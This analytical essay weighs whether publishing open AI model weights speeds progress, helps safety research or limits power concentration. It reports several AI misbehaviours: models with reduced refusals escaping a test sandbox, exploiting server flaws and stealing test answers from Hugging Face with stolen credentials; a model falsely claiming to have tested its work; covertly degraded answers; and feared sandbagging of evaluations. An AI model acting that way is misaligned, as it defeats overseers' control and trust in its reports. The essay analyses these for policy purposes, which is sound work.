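Publishing a training method helps rivals build their own models, while releasing weights mostly lets people use and adapt an existing model. Releasing weights also gives rivals some help with building, because nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture (how its parts fit together), and many developers publish a technical report with the weights. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

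After Meta published its Llama models and xAI published Grok, people who worry about AI takeover argued online about whether such releases had brought AGI closer. Some said the releases had made no difference, because neither company had revealed an important idea about architecture or training. Even some who strongly opposed publishing much more capable models agreed. They worried less about Llama than about companies continuing to publish models without saying at what point they would stop.

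Others replied by citing Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model. It was never the best of its kind, but outsiders used it to develop many new techniques, such as ControlNet, which lets a user set the outline or pose in a picture. If thousands of people build on the same free model, they can advance the field even if the model itself contains nothing new.

The sceptics doubted that this had happened with language models. Outsiders had found ways to merge several models into one, but the sceptics thought this added almost nothing to overall progress. Outsiders had also improved agents, which are models that use tools and act for their users, but they could have done so through a closed model's API.

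The disagreement depends partly on what AI still lacks. If more powerful AI requires larger training runs, a hobbyist with a copy of the weights can't contribute much. But some people think models are already nearly good enough and mainly need better "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it plan, remember and use tools. On that view, cheap experiments by thousands of people could bring AGI considerably closer, and publishing weights makes those experiments cheaper.

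### How fast rivals copy

Rivals have often caught up quickly without anyone publishing weights. A 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, gives three examples in which the developer kept the weights private. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 probably helped others build similar models sooner, because it attracted publicity, revealed useful ideas and encouraged people to write open-source tools. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build strong language models. OpenAI's ChatGPT added to the excitement about AI.

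Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds two examples of fast imitation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several companies built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on several tests 4.3 months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, according to *How far behind are open models*.

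Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one runner has shown that something is possible, others put in the effort to do it too. But these cases show only how soon followers caught up, and nobody knows when the same groups would have had the idea by themselves.

R1 is a better test of what openness adds, because DeepSeek published the weights and a description of its method. That probably helped many developers. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. If R1 sped up open developers, it seems either to have sped up closed ones at least as much or to have mattered less than something else, such as money for chips.

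Closed companies can learn from open ones. DeepSeek invented techniques that save memory and computing power, and Ho points out that companies with far more computing power can copy such ideas, especially when the models are open. This is probably the most direct way for an open release to bring powerful AI sooner, because the ideas reach the companies most likely to build it first. The effect depends much more on publishing the method than on releasing the weights.

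### Would rivals have found it anyway?

Defenders of open release often reply that rivals already know the methods or would soon have discovered them. Publishing a method that rivals already know does not speed them up. If they would have discovered it later, the speedup depends on how much later and how useful the method is.

Suppose a method lets a lab do the same research with a fraction *s* less computing power, and publication gives it to a rival *d* months before the rival would have found it. If computing power is all that limits the rival, it now gets through 1/(1 − *s*) months of its old work in each month, so its gain is

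months gained = *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

If the rival gets a method six months early and it saves a quarter of the computing power, the rival gains 6 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 2 months. If the method saves three-quarters, the same formula gives 18 months. Learning of an idea six months early is therefore worth much less than six months of progress, unless the idea is a breakthrough.

These gains also go to one rival, so powerful AI arrives sooner only if that rival would have been the first to build it or if its progress makes the leader hurry. A rival that learns a method still has to check that it works and then train a new model, perhaps for three months in Ho's example. Two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying could replace research.

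### How far open models trail

A popular argument against the fear that open release speeds up AI is that open models only follow closed ones. Several groups have measured how far behind open models are.

Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and found that, from January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better than that day's best open model, and measured the time since. It used a lenient rule, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap was six months.

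*How far behind are open models* used a simpler method on 17 tests. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 50 percent on a test, and an open model doing the same. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each record-breaking open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on another combined index. Mozilla used data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and CAISI tested one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, against American models.

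| Who measured | What they used | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | 9 tests, 2 of them held back from developers | About 8 months |
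| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Another combined index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |

The larger figures are probably more accurate for real work, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or not, and open developers seem to do so more. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work less well. Every estimate also leaves out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

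The measurements also differ on the trend. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months in its previous study to four, while yaroslavvb's figure fell from nearly ten months in December 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* suggests that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab pulls ahead with an advance such as reasoning, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap until the next advance. If that is right, an estimate depends a good deal on its timing in the cycle.

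None of these figures measures acceleration. Suppose the leading company would reach some level of ability in month 24 without pressure from open models, and in month 20 with it. If open models reach the same level four months after the company either way, the measured gap is four months in both cases, even though powerful AI came four months sooner in the second.

The gap between open and closed models does limit one kind of acceleration. The company that built last spring's best closed model can't learn how to reach that level from an open model that has only now matched it. But the open model can still contain a new technique, and its release can alarm the leading company into moving faster.

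The argument that open models only follow closed ones depends on their staying behind, and it's also uncertain how long they will. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that the best closed models can now complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such trends rarely continue so steadily, though, and other measurements show a growing gap.

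### Distillation

Open models keep up with closed ones partly because their developers can train them on the closed models' answers. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what makes it work so well.

Ho tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9 on the same test but only 33.8 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5. Ho cautiously concludes that distillation may let a developer reach nearly the same general ability with several times less computing power. Even that large a saving would not make up for a leader having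 ten times as much computing power, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Distillation weakens the case that withholding weights holds rivals back. When a developer sells access to a closed model, rivals can already train their own models on its answers, and the developer can only try to detect them or keep its best models off the market. But publishing the weights makes distillation even easier, because the developer can no longer limit how many answers anyone collects.

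A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, usually ends up somewhat worse than the original. Distillation therefore brings followers closer to the frontier without advancing it. A follower could still advance the frontier by using the computing power it saved to develop a new idea. Ho thinks catching up makes it easier to overtake later, although the companies with the most computing power remain the most likely to make the big discoveries.

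### What rivals did after R1 and K3

If open releases make competitors hurry, the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 should have done so. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and that K3 shook that confidence overnight. A week later, Interconnects' *Open models recap* described everything as accelerating, from model prices to the rivalry between America and China.

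That is evidence of alarm, which is one step in the acceleration argument, but alarmed people don't always speed up. Showing that K3 changed the pace would require comparing what a rival planned before 16 July with what it did afterwards, and companies seldom publish their training schedules. They also have other reasons to hurry. The investor Tunguz writes that the entire industry is working harder to catch up with Fable, a closed model.

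The evidence is better that open releases change whether rivals publish their own weights. Ho reports that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after R1 appeared and gave DeepSeek's success as a reason. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that a major American lab had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. The timing fits a reaction to K3 but doesn't prove that K3 was the cause.

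Such a change can later affect how fast AI develops. If one open release leads to several more, and each comes with a report on how the developer trained the model, useful methods will spread faster. Bostrom similarly raised the possibility in 2016 that early openness could become a custom that developers find hard to abandon when their systems become more powerful. But developers can also become less open. Meta, once the best-known champion of open models, had backed away from them by April 2026, although it said it would eventually release open versions of its next models.

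### Do free models leave the leaders with less money?

Dean Ball argues that open models slow AI down by taking revenue from the leading companies. Bostrom's analysis gives this some support, since a finished model is the kind of free product that can discourage commercial research. In another online discussion among AI safety researchers, one person expected the effect to be strongest in an intense race, when progress requires enormous investments that investors hope to earn back.

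Open models put pressure on prices. According to Axios, K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until June, and ranked above it in a comparison by the testing company Arena. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, had open weights. OpenRouter isn't typical, though, since most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't go through it.

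Lower prices don't necessarily mean less investment. A free model takes business mainly from closed models that are no better than it is, and customers still pay for work that only the best model can do. Interconnects describes this as perpetual catch-up, in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company selling those models can't rely on last year's model for revenue, so it has a stronger reason to finish the next one quickly. Tunguz makes the same point about competition in general, and notes that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter despite cheap alternatives.

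The two effects can easily offset each other. Suppose open releases reduce the leaders' research budgets by 10 percent but also give them shared ideas that make their research 5 percent more productive. If the amount of research also falls by 10 percent, progress slows by about 5.5 percent (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). If it falls by only 3 percent, because the labs cut their least useful projects first, progress speeds up by nearly 2 percent (0.97 × 1.05 ≈ 1.019). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

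The evidence so far doesn't favour Ball. More than a year after R1, Ho described American spending on data centres as larger than spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. It might have been larger still without open models, but a shortage of money didn't hold the leading companies back.

### When models do the research

So far, weights have mattered less than methods because a finished model hasn't helped much with building the next one. Weights will matter more as models become good at AI research. A company that downloads such a model gets something like extra research staff, and can run as many copies as its chips allow.

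When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's use with filters that detect requests about biology, hacking, distillation and frontier AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, says the filter on frontier AI development exists because the company is worried about speeding up AI development overall, although it is unsure how serious the danger is. It especially fears helping developers who will build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The filter covers work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a large model, but Anthropic says most AI research is unaffected.

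At first Anthropic hid the restriction. When a request triggered the filter, Fable gave a deliberately weaker answer without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even people who usually side with Anthropic on safety objected. Lambert called the secrecy "appalling".

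Anthropic apologised within two days and stopped concealing the restriction, but Fable still doesn't answer these requests. In Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the API, the request fails unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Goldman also reports a more fundamental criticism from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He argues that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research while denying that help to others, so the frontier still advances and Anthropic's lead grows. This is a strong point if the leading company determines when powerful AI arrives, because the filter then slows the followers but has little effect on when it arrives. Anthropic answers that it matters who gets the help, since the developers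 it blocks may be less careful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, allows that the motive may be partly commercial and thinks that would be legitimate too.

As of June, the effect on research speed was still limited. Anthropic found no lasting doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and judged that Mythos 5, the same model without some of the filters, was not close to replacing its researchers. In one case, the model's output stated that it had tested a piece of work from start to finish when it had not. But a much smaller speed-up can still matter. If a lab has 24 months of work left, a model that makes research 1.2 times as fast saves it four months.

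As with misuse, the risk of acceleration depends on how much an open model adds to what is already available. Suppose a closed model already lets a lab work 1.2 times as fast, so that a project takes 20 months. A new open model that raises the speedup to 1.25 would save less than a month, while one that raises it to 2 would save eight. The case for fearing acceleration is therefore weak if the open model trails what rivals can already use, and strong if it is far better at AI research than anything else they can get.

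Anthropic's restriction makes that second case more likely. When the filter blocks developers, they get Opus 4.8 instead. K3, which ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's comparison, was due to become downloadable seven weeks after Fable's launch. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so its ranking is weak evidence of skill at AI research. Still, if closed companies keep their best models' research ability for themselves, the release of a strong open model does more to speed up everyone else.

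The leaders' advantage could also grow, even if nobody's share of the world's chips changes. Ho expects companies with the most computing power to run more copies of better models on their own research. If their advantage does grow, open models would have less influence on when the first very powerful AI arrives, and more on how many other developers are close behind.

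## Does open release help safety research more than it helps capabilities?

An open release could bring powerful AI sooner and still leave the world better prepared for it, if the release speeds up safety research enough. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* warns that new weapons may far outpace defences against them, but acknowledges that openness is key to interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers.

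### What weights make possible

Users of a closed model can send it text and read its answers. Researchers who have the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and alter them to see how the answer changes. They can fine-tune the model with any data and any method, and keep a copy so that another team can repeat the experiment on the same model years later. When a company retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer check earlier results. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises scientists to use open weights whenever they can, and reviewers to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing such problems.

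*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) covers 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose experiments required access to model weights. About 67 percent fine-tuned a model, 27 percent examined its internals, and 27 percent compressed it to run on less computing power (some did more than one). In 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except write prompts. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's machines but tell them little about the process, which limits what researchers can conclude.

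Evo 2, an open model of DNA, is a recent example of what outsiders can learn from a model's weights. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In 2025 a team fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team could hardly have run this test through a closed interface. But there was no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, so nobody could tell how much the filtering had achieved. To answer that question for protein models, Maiwald and colleagues had to train their own, with and without the viral data.

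### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge argued in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) that withholding weights would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. Millidge expected alignment to come from trial and error on real models rather than from a theoretical breakthrough, and that work nearly always requires reading a model's activations or changing its weights. Capabilities researchers often need less access. An API is enough to build most products, and companies have a commercial reason to train stronger models themselves.

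Millidge also argued that universities and hobbyists could supply far more safety researchers, with more varied ideas, than the largest companies. Those companies probably had no more than 50 people each working on alignment and interpretability, and their projects tended to be similar. If everyone had stopped publishing large models in 2019, Millidge argued, researchers would have had the early language model BERT but not GPT-2 or Llama, and almost none of the recent interpretability work on large language models would exist.

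The claim that capabilities researchers gain less is harder to defend. Of the 174 papers in Miller and colleagues' sample that fine-tuned a model, 149 used new data, typically to improve the model's knowledge or performance. Compression makes models cheaper to run. Judging by the number of papers, open weights help capabilities research at least as much as safety research.

However, most of this work does little to bring more powerful AI closer. A team that adds Chinese vocabulary to Llama has made a useful tool, but it hasn't shown a leading company how to build its next model, and those companies learn little from finished weights. Some research also contributes to both safety and capabilities, such as training on human ratings, which Millidge counts as alignment work.

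Millidge's argument assumed that open models would stay well behind the best closed ones. Millidge would have opposed open release if open models began to advance the frontier themselves, or if developers published the code for capable agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the frontier, and OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment, although the escape doesn't show that they could have survived on their own. Even if the argument held in 2023, it may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

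### Safeguards that survive modification

Some research that needs model weights is about misuse. If a developer could make an open model very hard for attackers to retrain for harm, releasing it would do less to raise their chance of success.

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models. In their view, anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this so laborious that fewer people do it. Developers rarely check how laborious it is. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

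The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every training document with at least two terms linked to biological threats, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total, and they saw no damage to the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

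Maiwald and colleagues calculated that the computing power for one such attack would cost only about $50. In their own experiments with protein models, filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning restored the lost ability for $79 at most. An attacker also needs suitable data and the skill to use it, which may be harder to get than the money.

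In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with a second defense. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. Once every 50 training steps, they also reversed the usual weight update on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed three times as much fine-tuning to undo both defenses as to undo filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest.

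| | Models | What the researchers tried to keep out | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Knowledge related to biological threats | About 300 million tokens, or $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, up to 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 for the largest model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, up to 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens for the largest model, against 0.10 million after filtering alone |

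The token counts in the table aren't comparable, because the two teams used different tests of recovery. But if the twentyfold improvement carried over to O'Brien and colleagues' models, the $50 attack would cost $1,000. That might deter a curious teenager but not a funded group, and one group can upload the retrained model for everyone else.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science from the training data. It does less to reduce a model's general tendency to write abuse or obey harmful requests, and nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested defences against users who paste the missing information into the prompt, but none withstood an attacker who combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

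This research is valuable, but it is a weak reason to publish a frontier model. All three teams in the table needed full control of a model's weights and got it by training small models of their own. Much of the work also addresses a problem that publication creates, since the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban them. If better safeguards are coming, that is a reason to wait for them before publishing. Such safeguards would also help if somebody stole a closed model's weights.

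### How large the safety gain has to be

Alignment and interpretability research is meant to prevent loss of control, which acceleration makes more likely. It can therefore compensate for the time lost to acceleration, but only if there is enough research.

Suppose powerful AI would arrive in *T* months without a release and *g* months sooner with it, and the release makes safety research faster by a fraction *b*. By the time powerful AI arrives, researchers will have done as much work as they would otherwise have done in (1 + *b*)(*T* − *g*) months. This is more than *T* if

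*b* > *g* / (*T* − *g*)

If powerful AI is 36 months away and the release brings it two months closer, safety research has to become about 6 percent faster (2/34) to get the same amount done before it arrives. If powerful AI is only 12 months away, the research has to become 20 percent faster (2/10). If only outside researchers benefit from the release, and they do half of all safety research, they have to become about 12 percent faster in the first case and 40 percent faster in the second.

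These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also treats every month of safety research as equally useful, although research protects people only if the companies that build powerful AI apply it. Still, it shows why people who expect powerful AI soon should ask for stronger evidence that a release helps safety.

### Greenblatt's weighing

In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded with *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which weighs the deaths that open models with this ability might cause against how much they might help prevent an AI takeover.

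Greenblatt estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that such open models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of an even deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights were worth that much.

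The case for release therefore depends on larger dangers. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of people on average. Open models could reduce these dangers by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and making society more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concluded that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from misuse, but described such releases as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt would not campaign for them, and advised people who mainly fear takeover not to campaign against them.

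Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, and 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. On Greenblatt's estimates, a year of open releases therefore makes up for the deaths it causes if it reduces the larger danger by one part in 16,000.

But if the releases instead increase the larger danger by one part in 16,000, by speeding up AI, they double the expected deaths. The estimate of deaths from misuse could be wrong by a factor of ten and hardly affect the result. The result depends almost entirely on whether open models help safety more than they help capabilities. Greenblatt did not try to prove that they do, because the answer depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

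Greenblatt also said that open release would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. Models that significantly speed up research on biological weapons would probably be too dangerous to release as well, though Greenblatt was less certain about this. Releasing a weaker model could also be harmful if it revealed an important new technique that the other leading developers did not know. Greenblatt might still support releasing highly capable models if alignment were basically solved.

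It isn't clear whether closed models already speed up progress by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic found in June 2026 that AI had not lastingly doubled its pace of progress, but that doesn't rule out a smaller speedup. If closed models have reached 1.5, open ones will probably follow within a year, unless the gap between them grows.

Readers raised several objections. One suggested that pandemics make society more reactive and worse at making decisions, which would be dangerous at a critical time for AI. The same reader worried that countries such as North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, might be able to retrain one. Another pointed out that a dangerous model could deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, be published as harmless, and then start copying itself. That is a particular problem for Greenblatt's approach, because a threshold is useful only if tests can detect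 when a model has crossed it.

### Which models researchers use

The most damaging objection to Greenblatt's weighing was that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, R1 and V3. They preferred small ones, such as the 32-billion-parameter QwQ and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. A developer can publish small models without publishing its largest, and can filter biology knowledge out of them at little commercial cost, since customers who need it will probably use the large model.

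People replied that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and that large models will become more useful for research as the tools for studying them improve. Casper and colleagues also say that R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible, and cite two examples.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, counted the families of models that scientists used in 157,446 papers. The figures cover all of science, not just safety research. For the first half of 2026 they include:

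| Family | Share of papers that used one family | Share of papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

In Dunivin's count, Qwen and Llama, which come in many sizes, are far ahead of DeepSeek and Kimi, which are best known for very large models. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because Dunivin counted model families, not sizes. Scientists can also use an open model through somebody else's API without accessing its weights.

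Miller and colleagues attribute the preference to hardware limits. Most of the models they studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so a researcher could run them on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the largest of these, and few university groups have the hardware to run it, let alone retrain it.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a review of contributions to safety research, found that stronger models often helped. They showed the behaviour under study more often and more realistically, and they did much of the scoring and data generation. But frontier models were "rarely necessary". Research on evaluations depended on them more than most other safety research. Interpretability depended on them relatively little, although it is the field people most often cite when arguing for open weights.

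The preference for small models may last. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* suggests that once AI systems run most experiments, computing power will be scarcer than human labour, and researchers may choose models even further from the frontier than they do today. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an early sign of such automation in April, when AI systems carried out alignment research from start to finish after a little expert guidance.

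Small models may never try to deceive their testers, so researchers can't use them to study how a strong model would. Researchers outside the companies need access to the strongest models for that kind of work.

### Access without publication

A company could give chosen researchers most of what they need without publishing anything. It could let them read activations and fine-tune the model on its computers, provide a version that doesn't refuse requests, and promise to keep old versions available. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that developers could give auditors full access before a release. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for secure access for independent third parties, partly because models increasingly recognise tests and may hide what they can do. Greenblatt accepts that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits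 of open weights "substantially lower".

Companies have good commercial reasons not to offer this. Miller and colleagues point out that letting researchers see and control more may expose more of a company's trade secrets. A company can also turn away its critics or end their access after an embarrassing result. Other scientists can't repeat an experiment unless the company gives them access too. If companies approve only a few hundred people, they lose the variety of ideas that Millidge valued in the thousands who work on open models.

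Some technical methods offer options between keeping a model closed and publishing it. A developer can give researchers part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Encryption that would let people run a model without seeing its weights works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. A newer training method confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public version and, as Maiwald and colleagues note, keep the complete model for trusted users.

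Vetted access could replace most of what safety researchers would gain from the weights of the very largest models, because few researchers could run those models themselves. It is a poor replacement for small open models, which thousands of people already use without asking anyone. Project Glasswing shows that a company can organise vetted access for defenders. But most safety researchers don't yet have access that deep, so they still lose something when a company withholds its weights.

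### What the argument does for each hazard

Research on safeguards could directly reduce misuse, because a model that resists retraining gives attackers less help. It doesn't yet, because an attacker can undo the best filtering for which researchers have estimated a removal cost with less than $100 of computing power. Interpretability and alignment research do little to stop a person who wants to cause harm.

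The benefit to safety research can offset the acceleration that open release causes. This argument is most convincing for small and medium-sized models well behind the frontier, because many safety researchers use them and leading companies learn little from them. It is least convincing for a model like K3, because rival companies have enough chips to run and study it and most safety researchers do not.

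## Does open release prevent monopoly, and what does that do to the pace?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power and make the technology a public good. MIT Technology Review reported this view in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper Seger led in 2023, accepts that openness spreads control over AI but argues that some models then expected soon might be too dangerous to open.

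One part of the argument is that if most people depend on two or three closed models, the companies that own them choose what everyone may ask and who gets the best version. Andy Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, which signed the July letter. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he grants that many people who run the leading companies are thoughtful, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system". Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, which it set alone, are a fair example.

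The case against monopoly is also about ownership, because a customer who rents a model has to accept whatever the owner does to its price or behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its author works for Reflection AI, which makes open models, and the figure leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. Dissidents have more at stake than price. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending what they type to a provider. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates, though, when it calls open models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

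### Single points of failure

Stanford HAI reports that in the summer of 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 completely. A similar order could stop an American developer from publishing its next open model, but it could not switch off the copies that hospitals and companies already run. China's government values open weights for the same reason. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Chinese officials and armed forces can run such models offline, where no foreign provider can cut them off.

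The break-in at Hugging Face that July is a more complicated case. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking problems, with their refusals reduced. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to take them from its production database.

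Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not know who was behind them. Closed models' safeguards blocked the log because it contained real attack commands, so the staff used the open model GLM-5.2 and analyzed it in hours instead of the usual days.

Several providers' safeguards therefore failed the same customer at the same time, for the same reason. A second closed supplier would not have helped, but an open model did. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face vetted access to its security models, which suggests that part of the problem can be solved without publishing weights.

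The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the attack came from a leading company's closed models, so keeping the weights closed had not prevented it, and that OpenAI took about ten days to notice. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that OpenAI's own 37-page review showed the company had missed warning signs. These failures are a good reason not to trust closed companies to supervise themselves, but a poor reason to publish the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, because thousands of people could then run it with the refusals removed.

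The break-in also exposed a weak point in how open models are distributed, since people download most of the well-known ones from Hugging Face. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with any of them. If the intruder had, everyone who downloaded those models could have received altered files.

### What publishing the weights disperses

Anyone can own a copy of an open model, but it is useless without chips and electricity. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore calls such models "impure public goods" and compares them to a lighthouse that ships pay for through dues. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and only a few companies can assemble the hardware to serve it to customers, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. Fortune (2026) notes that companies using open models have to rent chips from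 cloud providers and often need more technical skill.

The rent goes largely to a few companies. Scott (2026) points out in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker co-founded and Sarah Myers West helps to lead, has made a similar criticism for years. A report that West co-wrote (AI Now Institute, 2025) compares the biggest technology companies to a casino. They can lose money on one AI product after another and still come out ahead, because whoever succeeds will need their infrastructure.

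Publishing a model's weights therefore spreads some kinds of power and leaves others where they were.

| Power over | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| What the model refuses to do | Its developer | Anyone who can modify a copy |
| Whether people can go on using it | Its developer and that developer's government | Whoever holds a copy and can run it |
| The chips and data centres it needs | A few large companies | The same companies |
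| The next version and its licence | Its developer | Its developer |

The first two rows matter a great deal to a hospital or a newspaper. But for anyone worried that one company or government will build an AI far stronger than anyone else's, the last two rows matter more, and publishing a model does not directly change either of them.

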